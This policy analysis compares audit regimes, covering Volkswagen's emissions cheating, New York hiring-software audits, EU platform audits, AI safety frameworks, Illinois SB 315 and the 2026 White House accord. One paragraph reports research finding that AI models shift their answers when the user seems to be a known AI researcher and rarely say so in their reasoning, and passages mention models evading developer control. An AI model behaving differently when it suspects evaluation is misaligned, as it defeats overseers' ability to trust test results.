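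The gap between emissions in official tests and emissions on the road had been growing for years, and for more than one pollutant. *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, used data on about 1.3 million cars. It found that new European cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. The average official figure fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, but emissions on the road fell by only 9%, so most of the improvement in the official figures did not happen on the road.

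The gap was larger for nitrogen oxides. Diesel cars approved under a limit of 180 milligrams per kilometre emitted about 800 on average, and those approved under the later limit of 80 emitted about 450. After the scandal, several governments retested diesel cars on the road and found that almost all recent models greatly exceeded the limits.

Volkswagen's fraud was therefore an extreme case of a common practice. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that carmakers could have met the limits on the road with existing technology. Some chose equipment that worked only in the test, for economic reasons. Buyers can notice a car's price and fuel bill but not its nitrogen oxide emissions, so a carmaker would have gained little by paying for cleaner exhaust.

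Carmakers could also seek approval in any EU country, and it was valid in all the others, as with the notified bodies that check medical devices. They hired the testing firms, and some tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories. This gave authorities and testing firms a reason to be lenient, but it does not explain why the defeat device worked. Even a strict and honest tester would have passed a Volkswagen, because the device kept its emissions low during the test.

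Outsiders found Volkswagen's fraud by testing cars on the road, where the software did not detect a test. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. The council expected the cars to do well and show Europe what stricter rules could achieve. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another up to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. California's regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company offered technical excuses and a recall that barely reduced emissions, and confessed only after the regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

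European officials had missed a chance to uncover the cheating. The European Commission's research centre reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011. But the European Parliament found that most governments did no extra tests to find out why, and that few people suspected carmakers were using banned software.

### What the EU changed

The EU's main reform was to test cars in real traffic with portable equipment and to add a longer, more realistic laboratory test. Carmakers must also tell the authorities how their emissions controls behave in different conditions. The Commission can now test cars, withdraw approvals and fine manufacturers, and independent groups may run their own tests.

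Governments must also check cars already on sale. The deal described in EUbusiness' *Dieselgate* (2017) requires them to check at least one in every 40,000 newly registered vehicles, and a fifth of those checks must include emissions tests. For 15 million new registrations a year, that means at least 375 checks, including 75 with emissions tests. That is few, but every car of a model runs the same software, so one good test can reveal cheating in hundreds of thousands of cars.

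The early results were encouraging. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the first road limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre. However, that limit was looser than both the 128 the Commission had proposed and the laboratory limit of 80. The road test also excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C, so the European Court of Auditors warned that carmakers might design cars to be clean only under the conditions it covers. It added that the cost of road tests could discourage independent groups from doing them.

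Carmakers had once gained from low carbon dioxide results in the laboratory test, but the EU's plans for later targets also gave them a reason to report high emissions. The EU planned to set these targets as percentage cuts from 2021 levels, so a higher starting figure would make them easier to meet. For 114 vehicles approved under the new test, carmakers declared emissions that were on average 4.5% higher than those measured. The Commission suspected that some figures were inflated and proposed using the measured ones instead.

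AI models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, which found small average shifts in models' answers when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher. The shifts were larger for a few researchers, and models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning.

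### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio". If software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

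Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these audits as job applicants would. In late 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found published audits for only 18 employers and notices to applicants for 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if software makes the decision alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human. Two employers could therefore use the same program, and only one would need an audit. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour.

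The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Withholding the audit may have been in those clients' interest. The city could fine them up to $1,500 a day, but a published audit with bad results could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

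In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, and reported that auditors often lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which could hide bias. In a hypothetical case, software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 50 women did not state their sex and only 10 of them advanced, the true rate for women would be 55 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.73. An auditor could still report 0.9 while following the rules exactly.

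The city did little to find such problems. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one violation. The comptroller examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. 75% of test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

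The comptroller's review worked like Gujarat's back-checks, but it exposed a careless regulator rather than a dishonest auditor. The city had relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, let alone whether the employer should have published an audit.

### The EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform and search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each company chooses and pays its auditor. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, did 17 of the first 19 audits, which the companies published in late 2024.

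Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or elections, but not whether it had assessed them well. Assessing and reducing these risks is the duty that matters most, and *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on it. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff, reports that 18 of the 19 services received adverse or qualified opinions overall, but an audit covers dozens of duties, and failing one is enough to produce such an opinion.

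Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, criticises auditors for letting platforms define the law's vague terms. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, and EY used Facebook's own definition of 72 hours. The law also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Such an audit shows whether Facebook follows its own rules, but not whether those rules satisfy the law.

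The auditors also did little testing. EY looked at a sample report of illegal content and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt, but Holznagel found no sign that auditors had submitted large numbers of reports to see how platforms responded. EY, KPMG and Deloitte said they gave no opinion on the design or operation of platforms' algorithms. Zornetta (2026) examined how auditors of all 19 services checked compliance with the law's transparency duties and also found significant problems with verification.

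Some of this caution is understandable. The law was new, and no one had agreed on what made a good risk assessment. An auditor that invented its own standard might later find that the Commission or a court disagreed. The audits also made platforms' definitions public, so campaigners can now argue that seven violations is too many. But the auditors were most cautious where the risk of a violation was greatest. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform for breaching it. The group argued that the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress therefore received no opinion on important parts of their risk management.

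X's auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow that advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and use of data contributed to risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but could not produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the next audit it hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

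X's reason for replacing FTI is not public, and only one other of the 19 services, AliExpress, changed its auditor. Still, FTI lost the client after writing the harshest report. Other auditors will have noticed, and nothing in the law prevented X from switching. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but it relied on its own investigation.

### Promises that AI developers write for themselves

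Frontier AI developers write the whole standard, not just the definitions as Facebook did. Since 2023, several have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. Some laws, including California's SB 53, require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

A company audited against a framework it wrote itself is more likely to pass if it promises less. Suppose one developer promises 60 days of outside testing before each release and manages only 50, while another promises 10 and does 10. The first fails its audit and the second passes, even though the first tested its model for five times as long. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness because its members set their own targets.

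The frameworks changed in both directions in 2025 and early 2026.

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds internal reports on whether safeguards are good enough | Stronger |
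| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows the threats from its own staff that its security must withstand | Weaker |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation, and covers models that might resist human control | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause if it cannot make a model safe enough, whatever rivals do | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promises regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Stronger |

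When OpenAI cut persuasion from its safety framework, it said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a closely related risk to its own framework, so the developers were not simply copying one another's cuts. The timing of Anthropic's change looks worse, because it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

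The clauses about rivals are the clearest sign of a race. OpenAI's framework says that before lowering its safeguards, the company would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. The company would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said, more mildly, that one company's security measures are much less effective unless the rest of the industry adopts them.

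Anthropic gave a similar reason for its larger change in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if it was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

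This argument may be correct. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that refuses to cut its precautions is more likely to lose to one that cuts them. A company that would never have kept its promise to pause is also more honest if it drops the promise. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because a rival did, a third company can cite OpenAI. Requiring a company to stay more protective than its rival slows this process but does not stop it, since the rival can cut its safeguards again.

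The texts cannot show whether the companies' precautions improved or worsened, because a developer can weaken a promise while spending more on safety, or keep a strict promise but interpret it loosely. They do show that a voluntary framework is a poor standard for an audit, since the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

A law could set a minimum for all frameworks, so that developers in its jurisdiction could no longer use rivals' conduct as an excuse for going below it. It could also make developers wait, perhaps 90 days, before a weaker promise takes effect, which would stop them from lowering a standard the week before a launch. Auditors could compare each framework with its previous version and with competitors' frameworks, and report what the developer had dropped. They would also need to run some tests that the developer cannot predict, from accounts that look like ordinary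 users' accounts.

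## How the AI audit rules of 2026 compare with the evidence

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and a White House accord asks them to do so voluntarily. Both let the developer choose the auditor, and neither includes random assignment, payment from a common pool or back-checks, which together made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The EU also lets developers choose their checkers in most cases, but it can fine a checker that breaks the rules.

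### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its audit requirement applies to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The act does not cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are, so its coverage could shrink as developers learn to train more efficiently.

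Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

From January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Since developers write their own frameworks, a developer could pass the audit with a weak one.

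The act contains several protections for the audit:

- The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.
- The auditor's pay may not depend on the results.
- The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, without redactions.
- The report must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among its staff, and the lead auditor must sign it.
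- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

These rules forbid paying an auditor a bonus for a good result, but they let the developer hire a different auditor the next year. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns money from a developer's models, as Accenture does from Anthropic's, could audit that developer. The act also sets no cooling-off period, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start work at the developer the following week.

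The act gives the state no routine right to see the full report. The developer must send a redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. If either office asks for access, the developer has to provide the report "with redactions". Another section exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, but it does not require the developer to hand one over. The state could still obtain a full copy from a willing developer or a whistleblower, or through a lawsuit.

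### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
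2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company partners with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The clause on outside auditors does not define independence or mention fees, access or publication. It also requires auditors to check only whether the company's controls work as intended, so an auditor could approve weak controls that work as the company planned.

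Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the four layers has one company inspect another. INPO's inspections of nuclear plants also have the backing of a powerful regulator and a common insurer. The accord has neither, although Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

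The accord will at least bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed that companies should hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Many developers may keep the same firms for the Illinois audits, since a new auditor would have to learn the company from the beginning.

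### California, Virginia and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an audit. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new model. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither state's law kept them.

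Other measures deal with the auditors themselves. California's SB 813 relies on independent verification organizations that the state would designate, and Virginia's HB 797 uses the same idea. A congressional discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on audits by such organizations. California's AB 1405 calls for a state register of AI auditors by 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits.

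Designation or registration would let a state exclude a bad auditor, a power that Illinois lacks. The evidence suggests that this power is not enough, because false readings were routine in Gujarat even though the state could withdraw an auditor's certificate.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and biometric identification. Most developers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems. A biometric system needs approval from a notified body if the EU's technical standards do not exist or its developer has not fully applied them. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products.

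A developer can choose any suitable notified body in the EU, as the breast-implant maker PIP could. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority checks it instead. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

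Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the models. It can use this power when it lacks enough information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a serious risk, but it does not have to evaluate every model each year. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to use outside evaluators for their riskiest models. They may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

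The table compares the four regimes that provide for outside checks.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | EU notified bodies | EU evaluations of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2028 | Auditors hired by end of 2026 | December 2027 for biometric systems | August 2026 |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer, from bodies that governments designate | European Commission |
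| Who pays | Developer | Not specified | Developer | European Commission |
| Conflict rules | No financial interest in each other | "Independent", without a definition | No consultancy or design work; independent of developer and its competitors | Experts independent of AI developers |
| Cooling-off period | None | None specified | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Not specified | Documents, data and, if necessary, the model | Model, including source code |
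| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Reports go to a board committee | Certificate details | No general duty |
| Who inspects the auditor | Nobody | Nobody specified | National authorities; Commission can investigate | Commission appoints the experts |
| Penalty on a bad auditor | None in the act | None specified | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; loss of designation | None specific |

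The EU's evaluations of general-purpose models most resemble Gujarat's reform, because the company being checked neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. But these evaluations depend on the Commission deciding to act and having enough experts. Illinois guarantees an audit every year but gives the auditor more reason to please the developer.

### One audit in Illinois, step by step

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to finish testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. In 2028 the company releases a model with a third of those tests unfinished but describes them as complete in its public report. The company has broken its own framework and may have made a false statement, which the act forbids. Its auditor could come under pressure at seven points.

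1. **Choosing the auditor.** The developer talks to three qualified firms and hires the one that plans to examine the fewest test records. The ban on financial interests does not prevent this. Random assignment from a list of qualified firms would.

2. **Getting access.** The auditor asks for the raw test results, but the developer offers only a summary and argues that the rest is not "reasonably necessary". The act does not name anyone to settle such a dispute quickly. A public inspector with the power to decide it would stop the developer from wearing the auditor down.

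3. **Reporting the problem internally.** A junior auditor finds the unfinished tests, and her manager worries about losing the client. Illinois protects employees from retaliation by their own employer if they disclose a violation in good faith. However, the act's ban on contracts that silence staff seems to cover only the developer's employees, and the developer can require auditors to keep information confidential. A duty to report serious faults directly to the state would override that promise.

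4. **Writing the report.** The developer sees a draft and argues that the missing tests were not a "material" deviation. The act sets no deadline for the final report, so the argument could continue for months. The developer could also end the contract before the auditor finishes, and would then have no report to publish. A fixed deadline and a duty on both sides to disclose early endings would limit these tactics. An inspector who repeated some of the auditor's checks could find a fault that had disappeared between drafts.

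5. **Publishing the report.** The developer redacts the details of the biological tests on grounds of public safety. It must describe the type of redaction and justify it, but the state receives the same redacted copy as everyone else. Officials could judge the justification if they had a right to read the full report.

6. **Imposing a penalty.** Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, or about ten minutes' income. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

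7. **Hiring for the next year.** The developer replaces the auditor, much as X replaced FTI after its harsh report under the EU's platform rules. It also shortens the testing promised in its framework, which it can do if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A fixed term for the auditor would prevent the first response, and a legal minimum for testing would limit the second.

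The act protects the audit much better after the auditor delivers its report than before. Once the developer receives a finding, it has to publish at least a redacted version and cannot legally lie about whether it followed its framework. A determined auditor could therefore seriously embarrass the developer. But if the auditor charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep the client for four more years, reporting a fault puts $4 million in fees at risk. The act does not fine an auditor for omitting the fault, so what the auditor would lose if exposed, L in the earlier calculation, depends on the damage to its reputation and any lawsuits under other laws.

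From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to share the cost of administering its act through fees to the emergency management agency. Legislators could expand those fees to pay for assigned auditors and back-checks without creating a new collection system.

### Supporters and critics

The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

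OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. They may have wanted outside checks on the whole industry. They also had little to lose, because they already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators. Their support alone does not show they captured the legislature, since nobody has shown that they weakened the bill.

OpenAI has also proposed a plan for governing frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state laws (preemption) than on how to measure risks or who would assess them. The institute thinks most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built", and that this work falls largely to policymakers rather than OpenAI.

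Federal preemption could end Illinois's audits before anyone knew whether they worked. The state's act already lets developers follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law that overrode the act could remove this condition.

Opinions of the White House accord differ more sharply. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

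The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but objects that companies don't have to adopt them. According to the article, little is likely to change until a safety failure costs a company more than it gains by racing ahead. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation instead, and the computer scientist Robin Jia questions putting "so much faith in self-policing".

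The evidence from other industries supports the critics on enforcement. Responsible Care, which also lacked real sanctions, did not make chemical companies cut pollution faster. The accord's supporters can reasonably reply that it will produce audits sooner than any American law. Those audits would be more useful if companies published them, because legislators could then see which methods worked before the Illinois duty begins. The accord allows for later legislation, suggesting that it may "make sense to codify" its steps in law. But the companies already take some of those steps or had already promised to, so signing it may have required little new of them.

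### Where AI differs from the older industries

AI auditors do not yet have settled standards, whereas auditors in Gujarat could measure pollution against a legal limit. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but professionals have not agreed on what those are for frontier AI. A developer could therefore choose the auditor with the easiest approach, even if every auditor were honest. MultiState points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Illinois could use that time to publish a minimum set of tests, even if auditors later needed to update it.

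Models also change between annual audits. A developer that releases a new model every two months could release five between one audit and the next. The developer must publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" model, but its own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial. An annual audit is better suited to checking whether a company follows a reliable process than to certifying its latest model. A shorter check before each major release would partly cover the models released between audits. The act also does not require developers to keep copies of audited models for back-checks.

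Starting in 2029, Illinois must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about serious incidents. A regulator can publish averages for hundreds of textile plants without identifying any of them, but with only six AI developers, readers could often guess which company had an incident. Officials may therefore leave out useful details. Naming the developer and withholding only the technical secrets would often give the public more information.

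Finally, some of the evidence in an AI audit is dangerous. Unlike a wastewater sample, a record of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Illinois therefore lets developers require auditors to work on site and limit the notes and copies they make. These limits are often justified, but they leave less for a later inspector to examine. The inspector could also work on site, provided the developer had to preserve the records there.

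Illinois cannot see the full audit report now, but it could do so and still keep the report secret. The state already receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and must limit them to officials with "a specific need to know". Legislators could apply the same rule to unredacted audit reports. The act already exempts those reports from freedom of information requests, so legislators would only need to require developers to provide them.
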